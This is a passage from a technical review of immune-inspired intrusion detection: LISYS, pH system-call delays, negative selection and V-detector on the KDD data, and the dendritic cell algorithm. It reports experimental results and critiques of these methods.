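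Detection was patchier. Balthrop and colleagues attacked the network themselves with a free security scanner. In the first group of five attacks, LISYS clearly detected two, a denial-of-service attack (which floods a computer to make it unusable) and an attack on an FTP server. It did not clearly detect the other three, which were an attack on the firewall, a search for machines that accept remote logins, and a search for little-used services. It also missed a stealthy scan for open services but easily found a much noisier one. Part of the trouble was that LISYS saw only the opening packets. Balthrop and colleagues cite an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect detector with this limitation would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack.

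Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, gave the full system a harder test. They used 62 days of traffic from a small laboratory network, about 6,700 packets a day, and kept the packets in their original order. They also filtered out less traffic. They kept outgoing web connections but relabelled them as if they all went through a single proxy server, which hid the variety of sites that people visited.

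To learn how hard the problem was, they first tried the simplest detector they could think of. It stored every distinct packet from the first 30 days, 860 in all, and flagged anything that wasn't on the list. It caught 97.7% of attack packets and raised 101.7 false alarms a day. Even on a network with about ten users, about 1.5% of the harmless packets were of a kind that hadn't appeared during the month of training.

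LISYS reduced this to 4.1 false alarms a day while flagging 61.4% of attack packets. This large improvement over the plain list shows that approximate matching and thresholds do help with new harmless traffic. However, LISYS raised about nine times as many false alarms per packet as in the 1999 test, even though Glickman and colleagues had made it more cautious by lengthening the tolerization period from 4 days to 20 and raising the threshold from 10 to 100. They observed that false alarms in real traffic can also come in bursts, which random drawing had concealed.

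They inserted five attacks and counted how many of 120 runs flagged at least one packet from each.

| Attack | Attack packets | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the firewall | 12 | 1 of 120 |
| Search for little-used services | 27 | 99 of 120 |
| Search for remote-login services | 56 | 83 of 120 |
| Denial of service | 284 | 119 of 120 |
| Attack on an FTP server | 576 | 109 of 120 |

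The attack that LISYS almost always missed was also the shortest, which fits Hofmeyr and Forrest's warning about attacks that need few connections.

Glickman and colleagues then removed parts of LISYS and added similar parts to the plain list. Removing the memory detectors made no significant difference, and neither did giving every computer the same representation. They thought memory made no difference because the attacks came a day apart, so detectors that had responded to one were still close to their threshold when the next began. The plain list improved greatly once it allowed approximate matches and learned from the operator's responses. In that form it caught between 80% and 98% of attack packets with around 20 false alarms a day. LISYS was better only for someone who needed fewer than about ten false alarms a day. The list also gave more consistent results, because LISYS used random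 detectors and could vary a good deal from run to run.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate performance. The researchers tuned the threshold and tolerization period on the same data they used to report results, although they tried only three settings. All three LISYS data sets came from one university department.

### Monitoring programs instead of connections

A network detector registers only that two computers are in contact. In its other line of work, the group studied what a program does. A program makes a request to the operating system, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, sends data or starts another program. In 1996 Forrest and three colleagues published "A Sense of Self for Unix Processes", which proposed defining a running program's "self" by short sequences of its system calls. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji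 (1998) gave evidence that such sequences distinguish normal from abnormal operation in several common programs. They recorded normal behaviour both by exercising a program in as many ways as they could and by tracing it while people used it.

Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, give an example of how the method works. Suppose that a program makes these calls when it runs normally:

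execve, brk, open, fstat, mmap, close, open, mmap, munmap

The detector slides a window of four calls along the sequence and records which calls came one, two and three places before each call. In this record, "close" always has "mmap" just before it, "fstat" two places before and "open" three places before. If the program later calls "close" immediately after "open", the detector counts an anomaly, because only "mmap" came just before "close" in the record. The method stores normal behaviour directly, so it doesn't need to generate random detectors.

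A program under attack often makes 99% of the same calls as usual. The few abnormal ones tend to come close together, so the detector counts recent anomalies as well as checking for individual ones.

### pH and graded delay

Somayaji and Forrest built this method into the core of the Linux operating system and called the result pH, for process homeostasis. Homeostasis is how a living body keeps conditions such as temperature stable through many small corrections.

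They didn't expect to eliminate false alarms, because normal activity keeps changing and some actions are ambiguous. For example, a change to a system file is legitimate if an administrator makes it and an intrusion if someone else does. Commercial detectors could already cut connections and kill programs, but in practice organizations couldn't use these responses widely because the risk of a wrong one was too high.

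pH was designed to make a wrong response cheap. It counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were anomalous. If that number is *n*, and *n* is at least 1, pH delays each call by

2^*n* × *k* hundredths of a second

where *k* is a setting that the administrator chooses. With *k* = 1, a single anomaly holds up each call by a fiftieth of a second, which nobody is likely to notice. Five anomalies mean about a third of a second per call. Ten mean about ten seconds per call, or nearly 22 minutes before the program gets through 128 calls. At that point most network connections have given up. The administrator can also have pH stop a program from launching any others once it has shown enough anomalies.

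Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a machine. Two went through the remote-login program. One used a hidden password and the other overloaded the program's memory. Delays only slowed these intruders, but the ban on launching programs stopped them. The third attack exploited a flaw in Linux itself through the mail program sendmail. The ban had no effect on it, because sendmail never had to launch the intruder's program directly. However, one of the processes produced 47 anomalies, and the delays grew to at least two hours.

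### False alarms in daily use

Somayaji and Forrest first installed pH on their own computers. Small programs such as a desktop clock and a battery monitor were among the first to have problems. They make the same calls over and over, so pH soon treated their normal behaviour as learned, and then slowed them down when the user moved a window. The program that controls the screen had the same problem, and delaying it could freeze the user's entire session or leave the video hardware in an inconsistent state. Starting and stopping that program a few times beforehand let pH learn the pattern and prevented most of these failures.

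Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, measured how often users had to intervene on four working computers. When pH wrongly delayed a program, the user could tell pH to stop the delay and resume learning. This measure includes only the false alarms that bothered users enough to correct them.

| Computer | Days on which pH could respond | Anomalies a day | User corrections a day | Programs with a usable profile at the end |
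|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 20 | 53.1 | 2.45 | 30% |
| One person's workstation | 18 | 31.3 | 0.45 | 26% |
| University mail and web server | 66 | 21.8 | 0.61 | 13% |
| School web server | 75 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 29% |

On the school's web server, someone had to correct pH only once every five days. Hofmeyr had left web servers out of the LISYS test because their traffic was too unpredictable, but a program that serves web pages does much the same thing whoever requests them. The same activity can look unpredictable in one kind of data and routine in another, so the choice of what to monitor may matter more than the detection algorithm.

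The machines aren't directly comparable because their settings differed. Somayaji let pH act on a profile after two stable days on the home computer and after seven on the others. Partway through, he also changed a setting on the home computer so that pH would finish profiles sooner, which he acknowledged caused more false alarms.

The last column shows why all four results need caution. pH responded to a program only once it had a stable profile for it, and it had one for fewer than a third of the programs. It never formed a stable profile for complicated, heavily used programs such as the Emacs text editor or the Mozilla web browser. Those programs caused no false alarms because pH wasn't protecting them. On the home computer, small clusters of anomalies became more frequent as pH finished more profiles, so protecting more programs would probably have caused more false alarms.

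Somayaji also looked into the causes. On the home computer, 21 programs produced ten or more anomalies close together. Six of them were involved in weekly maintenance jobs or nightly backups. The other 15 were ordinary programs that he had used in a new way, including the commands for copying files and changing permissions. He wrote that pH "was acting properly" in these cases, and by its own definition it was, since the behaviour was new. But detecting new behaviour doesn't help a user who just wants to copy a file.

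pH could correct some of its own mistakes. After 30 scattered anomalies from one program, it accepted the new behaviour as normal. In one case this took almost two days, during which pH repeatedly slowed the program that ran the screen. A lower limit would have helped the user sooner, but it would also have made it easier for an attacker to get malicious behaviour accepted in the same way. Somayaji and Forrest recognized this risk and recommended a low limit only while a system was new.

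### Why acting on an alarm costs more than reporting it

LISYS only reported what it detected. Hofmeyr and Forrest considered having it block suspicious computers from network services, but called automated response "a tricky issue" because a wrong response could stop legitimate work. They compared wrong responses to autoimmunity. This comparison is more exact than that of Somayaji and colleagues, who had applied the word to false alarms in general. In an autoimmune disease, the attack on the tissue does the damage, and a T cell that recognizes the body's own protein but never attacks does no harm.

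When a detector only reports, a false alarm takes some of the operator's attention, but the connection goes ahead. If the detector blocks, a false alarm stops a legitimate user's connection, and the user may not know why. At the rate estimated above for LISYS, about 1 alarm in 14 is real, so for each real incident an operator would investigate 13 harmless events, and automatic blocking would shut out legitimate users 13 times.

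A system that only reports suspected attacks also leaves time to check them. LISYS's operator had a day to give the second signal, which cut false alarms by a factor of 3. A system meant to stop an attack can't wait that long, and if it acts first, the operator's answer can only prevent the next mistake. Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to replace the operator with some automatic sign of damage, an idea that other researchers soon took much further. pH slowed programs partly to give the user time to decide before much had happened.

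An automatic response also gives attackers something to exploit. Somayaji and Forrest warned that someone could deliberately provoke unusual but harmless behaviour in a program so that pH would slow it to a halt. The attacker wouldn't need to break into anything. With a detector that only reports, the same trick produces many false alarms, which are a nuisance and perhaps a useful distraction for the attacker, but the program keeps running.

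## 2001 to 2011: failures of scale and generalization

LISYS recorded little about a connection beyond which computers were in contact and for what service. Some attacks look normal at that level, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password from a computer that connects to the server every day. To catch this, a detector needs more information about what happens during the connection. Between 2001 and 2007, two research groups tested negative selection on more detailed descriptions of network traffic, and it performed badly.

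Three faults contributed to these failures, and they are easy to confuse because they often occurred together. Generating the detectors took too much computing. The representation (how the data and detectors were encoded and compared) could not capture what distinguished attacks from normal traffic. The samples of normal traffic were too small to be representative.

### Thirty-three features per connection

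In *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* (2001), Kim and Bentley used a public recording of packet headers. They computed 33 features for each connection, such as its duration, the number of packets, and any errors in the opening exchange of messages. They divided each numerical feature's range into intervals and gave each interval a digit, so each connection became a string of 33 digits.

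The recording of normal traffic lasted only 15 to 20 minutes, which was too short to learn what was normal for a particular computer. Kim and Bentley therefore sorted the connections into 13 classes and tested one of the smaller ones, which held 192 outgoing connections to mail servers. They generated detectors from 154 of these and kept the other 38 to measure false alarms. They also tested the detectors on traffic recorded during four simulated intrusions, including password guessing and scanning, and on 500 random strings.

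Kim and Bentley used r-contiguous matching, and the 1994 formulas pointed to an *r* of 3 or 4. With *r* at 4, the formulas predicted that 955 candidates would yield 535 detectors, but the program ran for a day without finding one. They raised *r* to 9, which cut the time to about 72 seconds per detector. They then did five runs of 1,000 detectors, and each run took about 20 hours.

| Test data | Number of examples | Flagged by 100 detectors | Flagged by 1,000 detectors |
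|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 273 | 9.45% | 14.21% |
| Attack 2 | 190 | 10.11% | 14.08% |
| Attack 3 | 1,151 | 11.14% | 15.90% |
| Attack 4 | 273 | 10.62% | 15.09% |
| Random strings | 500 | 0.48% | 2.28% |
| Unseen normal connections | 38 | 7.89% | 12.63% |

The detectors flagged less than 16% of each attack and 12.63% of normal connections they had not seen before. An alarm would therefore raise the odds that a connection was part of an attack by no more than about a quarter. The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 38 connections, of which an average of 4.8 were flagged. Kim and Bentley also suspected that the attack recordings contained some of the same patterns as normal traffic, which may have lowered the detection rates.

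### Why more detectors would not have helped

Kim and Bentley expected poor results from so few detectors. They calculated that detecting 80% of nonself would take 643,775,165 detectors, which the same computer would need about 1,429 years to generate. Even if processor speed kept doubling every 18 months, a computer would not be able to generate them in an hour for about 35 years.

The printed number seems to be ten times too high, probably because a decimal point is missing. The version of the formula that fits the paper's other figures gives 64,377,516.5 at these settings, which still means about 143 years.

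The formula predicted these results poorly. It implied that 1,000 detectors would catch about 1 random string in 40,000, but they caught 1 in 44. It also implied that almost every candidate would survive when *r* was 9, but Kim and Bentley needed between two and three candidates for each detector. The formula assumes that two strings have a one in ten chance of agreeing on any given digit. Some features of real connections hardly vary, which probably made agreement much more common.

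In the table, increasing the number of detectors from 100 to 1,000 raised the detection rates for the four attacks by 40 to 50%, but it also raised the false positive rate by 60%. With 64 million detectors, the system would presumably have flagged most attacks and much of the new normal traffic too.

Kim and Bentley attributed part of the problem to the representation. A richer description of self needs longer strings, and they found that longer strings need a huge number of detectors. When each position can hold any of ten digits, raising *r* by 1 makes each detector about ten times as specific, so the system needs about ten times as many.

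Contiguous matching also can't relate features that are far apart in the string. Suppose an attack combines an opening error (position 5) with an unusual number of packets (position 25), either of which may be harmless alone. A contiguous detector can require both only if it also fixes the 19 features in between, and it will miss the attack whenever one of those features changes. The designer chooses the order of the features, so related features may be far apart for no good reason.

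A different matching rule could avoid this, but the 1994 formulas and D'haeseleer and colleagues' fast algorithms for generating detectors would no longer apply. The designer would have to guess how many detectors to generate.

### Clonal selection with a filter

Kim and Bentley themselves proposed a smaller role for negative selection. They pointed out that the thymus only removes harmful cells. The immune system gets good detectors from clonal selection, in which lymphocytes that fit a microbe multiply and mutate.

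Kim and Bentley, in *Towards an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, built a genetic algorithm along these lines. Each detector was a rule, such as "the protocol is TCP or UDP, and there were fewer than ten packets". A rule could ignore any feature, so it could combine two distant ones without fixing everything between them. The algorithm worked as follows:

1. It starts with 300 random rules.
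2. It picks a nonself example and a small group of rules at random. The rule in the group that matches the example gains fitness, and if several match, they share it. The algorithm repeats this many times.
3. It breeds new rules from the fittest ones by recombining and mutating them.
4. It compares each new rule with the self examples and discards any rule that matches one. This is the negative selection step.
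5. The surviving new rules replace the least fit old ones, and the cycle repeats for up to 50 generations.

The size of the group in step 2 controls how specialized the rules become. If each group has only one rule, rules do not compete, and those that match many examples take over. In larger groups, a specialized rule can win when the algorithm picks an example that few other rules match.

Kim and Bentley tested the method on three standard data sets, holding out a tenth of the data each time. With groups of ten, it detected 95.7% of malignant breast tumours and wrongly flagged 5.4% of benign ones. In telling American politicians' parties apart by their votes, it had a detection rate of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. On measurements of iris flowers, it detected at least 95% of nonself with at most 5% false positives.

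These results are much better than those on network traffic, but the task was much easier. The data sets had between 150 and 699 examples, and Kim and Bentley left out network data because it was too large for this kind of test. The algorithm, which they described as a way to build a misuse detector, also needs labelled examples of nonself. It therefore loses the main attraction of negative selection, which is that no examples of attacks are needed.

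The filter in step 4 guarantees only that no rule matches the self examples in the training data. The false positive rate was therefore always zero on those examples, but it reached 10% on new ones. Larger groups raised the rate on new examples, because some rules became specialized to unrepresentative examples. On the voting data, it rose from 2.4% with groups of one to 7.1% with groups of 240.

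### Spherical detectors and the KDD data

Other researchers replaced strings with points. A connection with *n* numerical features, each scaled between 0 and 1, is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A detector is a sphere that flags any point inside it. Zhou Ji and Dipankar Dasgupta developed V-detector, a version in which the spheres vary in size. The algorithm picks a random point that is not too close to a normal example or inside an existing detector. It then expands a sphere around that point until the sphere reaches the area around the nearest normal example. The algorithm stops when enough random points in a row land inside existing detectors. A coverage target of 99% requires 100.

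Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, compared V-detector with three other methods that learn from normal examples:

- Positive detection puts a small sphere around each normal example and flags everything outside the spheres.
- A Parzen window estimates how densely the normal examples lie around a point and flags points where the density is low.
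- A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of the normal examples. The user chooses roughly what share of them it may leave outside.

Stibor and colleagues used data from the KDD Cup 1999, a data-mining competition. Each record describes one network connection by 41 features. They drew 20 random samples, each with 9,727 normal records and 39,256 attack records. They trained each method on the normal records in a sample and then tested it on the whole sample.

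| Method | Attacks detected | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| V-detector, best setting | 2.66% | 0% |
| Positive detection | 100% | 0% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0% |
| One-class SVM, 1% left outside | 99.82% | 0.99% |

V-detector missed almost everything. It usually stopped after making only one or two detectors, even though its coverage target was 99%.

### Why 41 dimensions defeated the spheres

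In a follow-up paper, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, traced the failure to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. The volume of an *n*-dimensional sphere of radius *r* is

*V* = π^(*n*/2) × *r*^*n* / Γ(*n*/2 + 1)

where Γ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. A sphere of radius 0.5 just fits inside the cube, whose volume is 1. In two dimensions it fills 79% of the cube, in three 52%, and in ten only 0.25%. In 41 dimensions it fills about 6 × 10^−22 of the cube, so no practical number of small detectors could cover the space.

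Large detectors fail for a different reason. Stibor and colleagues gave the example of a sphere of radius 3, whose volume is about 5 × 10^10. Most of it lies outside the cube, and they concluded that it also leaves much of the cube uncovered, because the cube's volume is concentrated towards its corners.

The second half of that explanation seems wrong. The squared distance between two random points in the cube averages 41/6, or about 6.8, so they are typically about 2.6 apart. A sphere of radius 3 around a random point therefore contains roughly 95% of the cube. V-detector probably did cover nearly all the space, as its stopping rule indicated.

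Unlike random points, network records lie near the corners of the cube, because most of their features are close to 0 or 1. The squared distance from a random point to a corner averages 41/3, so the typical distance is about 3.7. A detector stops growing at the nearest normal record, so it can catch an attack only if the attack is closer to its centre than all 9,727 normal records are. With only one or two detectors, this will rarely happen.

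V-detector's coverage target thus depends on the assumption, which Esponda and colleagues had made explicit, that an attack is equally likely to fall anywhere in the space. Detectors that cover 99% of the space can still miss most attacks if most attacks fall in the other 1%.

### Defects of the KDD comparison

The other methods' near-perfect scores also call for caution, because the normal records in the test were the same ones the methods had trained on. Positive detection therefore could not raise a false alarm. Stibor and colleagues later acknowledged that such a test is not a representative measure of how a method handles new data.

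Positive detection caught 100% of attacks with 0% false alarms even when its spheres had a radius of 0.000005. At that size, it flags practically everything that isn't a copy of a training record, so the result shows only that no attack record was identical to a normal one. In 2003, Glickman and colleagues tried a plain list of packets, which worked in much the same way and raised over 100 false alarms a day on new traffic.

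The KDD data have other defects. The records came from the DARPA trial that Axelsson had criticized for using the same kind of background traffic in training and testing. About 80% of the records are attacks, whereas attacks are rare on a real network. If attacks made up 2 in 100,000 events, as in Axelsson's example, the SVM's rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

Nearly 99% of the attack records belong to denial-of-service attacks, which produce many similar records. A method that caught only these attacks would score 98.9%. Unauthorized access from outside makes up 0.03% of the attack records, or about 11 records in an average sample. Attempts by a user to gain an administrator's powers make up 0.001%, or at most one record. With so few examples, the test provides almost no evidence of how well a method detects break-ins.

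V-detector's failure is still informative, because it did badly on a test that was easy for the other methods.

### Ji and Dasgupta's defence

Ji and Dasgupta (2006), in *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms*, replied that many of the reported problems came from improper use or were difficulties that other methods share. They argued that negative selection is flexible, since a designer can choose a distance measure that suits the data, and that no method suits every data set. They also stressed that data representation "plays a major role".

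Some of the critics' own results supported negative selection. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, Stibor (2006) reported that both V-detector and positive detection did better than the statistical methods on data with few dimensions. High-dimensional data also cause trouble for many other methods.

But in 2007, Stibor and Timmis responded in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection...* with a test that only V-detector failed. They used images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels and so 784 dimensions, and treated one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Even with an improved coverage estimate that Ji and Dasgupta had proposed, V-detector never finished generating detectors, including when Stibor and Timmis cut the training set to 60 images.

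The other two methods produced usable results on images they had not trained on. At one setting, positive detection caught 79% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged 7.6% of normal images. At a similar false positive rate of 7.0%, the SVM caught 69%. But the SVM was much faster, taking less than five minutes for all ten digits at every setting, while positive detection took about two hours for one digit at one setting.

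Ji and Dasgupta had called positive detection unrealistic when there are many normal examples, because it has to compare each new point with all of them. Stibor and Timmis did find the full training set too slow to use, so they cut it to a tenth of its size. Averaging groups of similar images gave fewer false alarms than keeping a random tenth, with only slightly lower detection. In *V-detector* (2009), Ji and Dasgupta developed their method further and argued that it could work with other distance measures and kinds of data. A better distance measure might well help, but to choose one, the designer would need to know something about how attacks differ from normal activity.

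Choosing the size of the spheres raises the same difficulty. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that both negative and positive detection needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data to reach high accuracy, while the one-class SVM needed only normal data. In the KDD test, Stibor and colleagues had searched for the radius that gave V-detector its best results, which they could do only because they already had attacks to test on.

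### Negative selection without generating detectors

Further progress with string detectors also seemed unlikely. Stibor imagined a network on which 254 computers contact 254 outside servers through 500 ports. If every combination were normal, self would contain about 32 million strings. With the string length and *r* used in LISYS, finding one detector would take about 10^66,781 random candidates. This is an extreme case, since few networks use nearly every combination.

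Stibor also gave a more general reason to expect detectors to be hard to generate. For every self string and every position, a valid detector must differ from the string in at least one of the next *r* bits. Finding a detector that meets all these conditions is a satisfiability problem, a kind of logic problem that can be very hard. He concluded that the number of steps needed to generate all the detectors grows at least as fast as 2^*r*, and that further work on negative selection for intrusion detection was not worthwhile.

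Michael Elberfeld and Johannes Textor got around the obstacle by not listing the detectors. *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection* (2009) showed how to build a compressed representation of the whole set in polynomial time, so the time no longer grows exponentially with the amount of self. In 2011, they reported an automaton that can be built in time proportional to the product of *r*, the number of self strings, their length, and the number of symbols in the alphabet. The time to classify a new string depends only on its length.

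For 154 strings of 33 digits and an *r* of 9, that product is about 460,000. Even if each unit stands for many operations, a computer could finish in seconds what Kim and Bentley thought would take centuries. The comparison is rough because their matching rule worked on intervals, but it shows that the long computing time came from the method of generating detectors and was avoidable.

The automaton behaves as if the system had every valid detector, including any 1,000 that Kim and Bentley might have generated. It would therefore flag every normal connection that those detectors flagged, and probably many more. The automaton's speed would have let Kim and Bentley discover sooner that the detectors could not separate attacks from new normal traffic.

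Textor's *Negative Selection Algorithms* describes one improvement that the compressed form makes possible. The program counts how many valid detectors match a string and uses the count as a score, instead of raising an alarm at a single match. The user can then set a threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms. This helps only if attacks tend to score higher than harmless new strings, which again depends on the representation.

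Textor's good results on 14 data sets are consistent with this. Textor describes them all as sequence data, where neighbouring symbols are often related. Contiguous matching suits such data much better than it suits 33 features in an arbitrary order.

### Poor representation and incomplete samples

An experiment in Stibor's thesis shows how representation affects generalization. He encoded 1,000 points clustered in a square as 16-bit strings, with eight bits per coordinate. A good detector set should leave holes in and around the cluster, so that new normal points fall into them. The holes appeared there when *r* was between 8 and 10. When *r* was less than 8, a detector could not cover a whole coordinate, and the holes appeared in places unrelated to the cluster.

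A detector must therefore be long enough to span the meaningful parts of the string. But lengthening the detectors removes holes, so the system flags more of the normal strings missing from its sample. With 33 features, a detector long enough to relate distant features would be so specific that almost any new connection would raise an alarm. A larger sample would reduce these false alarms, but the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of features that no practical recording could contain most of the normal ones.

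Researchers can test whether the small sample or the representation is the bigger fault by training on increasing amounts of normal data and measuring the false alarm and detection rates on connections held out from training. If false alarms fall and detection stays about the same, the sample was too small. If both rates fall together, the representation can't distinguish attacks from new normal activity, and more data won't fix it. Kim and Bentley's 192 examples were far too few for this test, and the KDD comparison held out no normal records.

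## 2002 to 2013: signs of damage in place of self and nonself

Negative selection would raise false alarms even with an ideal representation and a complete recording of past traffic, because its detectors flag anything unfamiliar, and unfamiliar activity is often harmless. If 1% of harmless connections are of a kind absent from the training data, a detector that catches everything new has a false positive rate of 1%. Longer training lowers this rate but can't bring it to zero, because normal use keeps changing.

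Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues (2003), in *Danger Theory*, pointed out that most nonself is harmless and some self does damage. For example, an employee might steal files using the same commands he uses every day. Kephart had already made the point about nonself in 1994. Aickelin's group looked for an answer in a dispute among immunologists.

### Danger theory in immunology

In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to damage, whether or not the cause is foreign. A simple division into self and nonself doesn't easily explain why the body tolerates food and gut bacteria, or why a pregnant woman's immune system doesn't attack the fetus. It also doesn't easily explain why vaccines that contain a foreign protein often need an adjuvant, an added ingredient that stimulates the immune system.

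Her explanation starts with the two ways cells die. In apoptosis, a cell shuts down in an orderly way as part of normal maintenance. In necrosis, injury or infection makes it burst and spill its contents. Dendritic cells detect signs of both. They also collect protein fragments, called antigens, from the tissue around them and carry them to a lymph node to show to T cells. If a dendritic cell has detected signs of necrosis, it also gives the second signal, and any T cell that matches the antigen attacks. If it has detected mostly signs of apoptosis, it switches the matching T cells off.

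A dendritic cell picks up whatever is nearby, including the body's own proteins. Danger theory therefore predicts some attacks on healthy tissue during an infection, as Aickelin and Cayzer (2002) explain in *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems*. These attacks should stop by themselves, because once the damage ends, the T cells responsible keep meeting the body's proteins without a second signal and die.

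Immunologists were slow to accept Matzinger's danger theory. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, attributed this to a lack of experimental evidence and noted that nobody had found a single "danger signal". Charles Janeway had already proposed in 1989 that dendritic cells respond to molecules found only in microbes, which also explains why adjuvants work. Gut bacteria are a problem for his theory because they carry those molecules and survive. Matzinger's theory has trouble with surgical cuts, which cause damage but call for no attack. *Designing an Artificial Immune System inspired Intrusion Detection System* (2022) still treats danger theory as one of two main models of immunity, but adds that later researchers speak of "damage" and have examined flaws in how the theory handles cancer and grafts.

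### From damaged tissue to damaged computers

Aickelin and Cayzer said they cared little whether the theory was true and wanted to know whether it could help people build better artificial systems. Their candidate danger signals included too much or too little memory use, inappropriate disk activity, unexpectedly frequent file changes, and programs that end abnormally. A detector would then examine whatever was "near" the signal. Nearness is physical in the body, but on a computer it might mean that two programs ran at the same time or used the same files.

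LISYS had relied on a human operator for its second signal, and the new proposal was to measure one automatically. Suppose 1% of harmless events are unfamiliar, 1% coincide with a sign of damage, and the two are independent. Then only 1 harmless event in 10,000 has both, so raising an alarm only when both occur cuts false alarms a hundredfold. The reduction is smaller if unfamiliar events tend to produce signs of damage, as when a new backup program keeps the disk busy.

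Waiting for damage also has a cost, because some has to happen first. Aickelin and Cayzer wanted signals that appear early, after only limited harm. (A guardrail that screens a request has no damage to measure yet.)

In 2003 Aickelin and colleagues proposed a research project that would bring together computer scientists and laboratory immunologists. They planned to combine alerts about actual damage with minor alerts, which might be innocent or preparation for an attack. For example, an intruder might use any of several scanning tools to find vulnerable machines before flooding a network. A system that linked the damage to scanning in general would not depend on which tool the intruder chose.

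### The dendritic cell algorithm

The project's best-known product was the dendritic cell algorithm, which Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer (2005), in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection*, first described. It takes two streams of data. One consists of labels for the things under suspicion, such as the identification numbers of running programs. These labels play the part of antigens. The other consists of measurements of the whole computer, which a person has sorted into four kinds of signal:

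- A pathogen signal is a strong sign of attack, such as a burst of a particular error message.
- A danger signal is a weaker sign, such as heavy network traffic.
- A safe signal is a sign of normal operation, such as traffic at a steady rate.
- An inflammation signal amplifies the other three but has no effect alone.

The algorithm runs many artificial cells at once, often 100. Each goes through the same cycle:

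1. The cell picks up labels from programs that are active at that moment and stores them.
2. It reads the current signals and calculates three weighted sums, using the weights in the table below. It adds each result to a running total.
3. When the migration total passes the cell's threshold, the cell stops collecting. Thresholds can differ, so some cells cover a longer period than others.
4. The cell compares its other two totals. If the anomalous total is larger, it marks every label it holds as anomalous. Otherwise it marks them all as normal.
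5. The cell resets and starts again.

| Signal | Weight in migration total | Weight in normal total | Weight in anomalous total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Danger | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe | 2 | 3 | −3 |

With signal strengths *P*, *D* and *S*, inflammation *I*, and weights *w*, each sum is

(*w_P* *P* + *w_D* *D* + *w_S* *S*) / (|*w_P*| + |*w_D*| + |*w_S*|) × (1 + *I*)/2

The published formula leaves out the absolute values, but without them the anomalous sum would involve dividing by zero.

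A program's final score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its labels that cells marked as anomalous. The algorithm never compares a label with a record of self, so it doesn't have to generate detectors. In Matzinger's theory, T cells need both a match and a second signal, but the dendritic cell algorithm uses only the second signal.

### A worked example

A later version removes most of the randomness. *The Suitability of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Robotic Security Applications* (Oates, 2010) analyses a form of it that also removes the pathogen signal. Each second, a cell adds *D* + *S* to its migration total and *D* − 2*S* to a single context total, *K*, and a positive *K* indicates an anomaly.

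Suppose a text editor runs for four seconds and a scanning program runs for the next four. Each cell picks up one label per second from each running program.

| Seconds | Program | *D* | *S* | Added to migration total | Added to *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Editor | 10 | 40 | 50 a second | −70 a second |
| 5 to 8 | Scanner | 90 | 10 | 100 a second | +70 a second |

The first cell has a threshold of 100. It reaches that threshold after two seconds with *K* at −140, so it marks two editor labels as normal. It does the same after four seconds. During the scan, it reaches the threshold every second with *K* at +70 and marks four scanner labels as anomalous.

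The second cell has a threshold of 250, which it first reaches in the fifth second. By then *K* is −280 + 70 = −210, so the cell marks four editor labels and one scanner label as normal. It reaches the threshold again in the eighth second, with *K* at +210, and marks three scanner labels as anomalous.

The editor scores 0 out of 8. The scanner scores 7 out of 8, or 0.875, because the slower cell mixed the scanner's first second with the quiet period. If a web browser had also been running from the fifth second to the eighth, every cell would have collected the browser's labels along with the scanner's, and the browser would have scored 0.875 too.

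### Tests on port scans

A port scan sends messages to many computers to find out which are running and what services they offer. *Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin, 2010; first presented in 2006) tested whether the algorithm could detect a scan launched from the monitored machine. The researchers logged in remotely, scanned over 1,000 addresses, waited 30 seconds, and then copied a file to another machine as an example of normal use. They ran each version of the test ten times.

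| Signals | Scan labels marked anomalous | File-transfer labels marked anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Danger and safe | 84% | 38% |
| Danger, safe and pathogen | 91% | 43% |
| The same three, with more weight on safe | 83% | 18% |
| All four, with more weight on safe | 80% | 35% |

An alarm threshold of 50% would separate the two averages in every row, but individual runs varied enough that some file transfers would probably have crossed it. The test also used only one attack and one main harmless task, so it can't show how often the algorithm would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

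The scan and the file transfer never overlapped. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection*, tested the harder case, where a scan runs during normal activity. They used a stealthier scan of 254 addresses, which left no trace in the normal system logs, and recorded nearly two hours of activity with seven signals. When nobody else was using the machine, the scan scored above 0.5 until it slowed down. In a second recording, someone browsed the web with Firefox, downloaded files and chatted while the scan ran. Over that whole session, the scan and Firefox both averaged 0.16, so no threshold on the average could separate them.

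The browser in the worked example has the same problem. Danger theory predicts something similar for healthy tissue near an infection, but in the theory, the T cells that wrongly react to that tissue die once the damage stops. The algorithm has no equivalent correction.

Greensmith and Aickelin suggested also counting how many labels each program produced. The scan accounted for nearly 90% of the labels when it was most active, and Firefox for under 10%. Counting labels might have cleared Firefox, but it would also help an attacker whose program needed few system calls.

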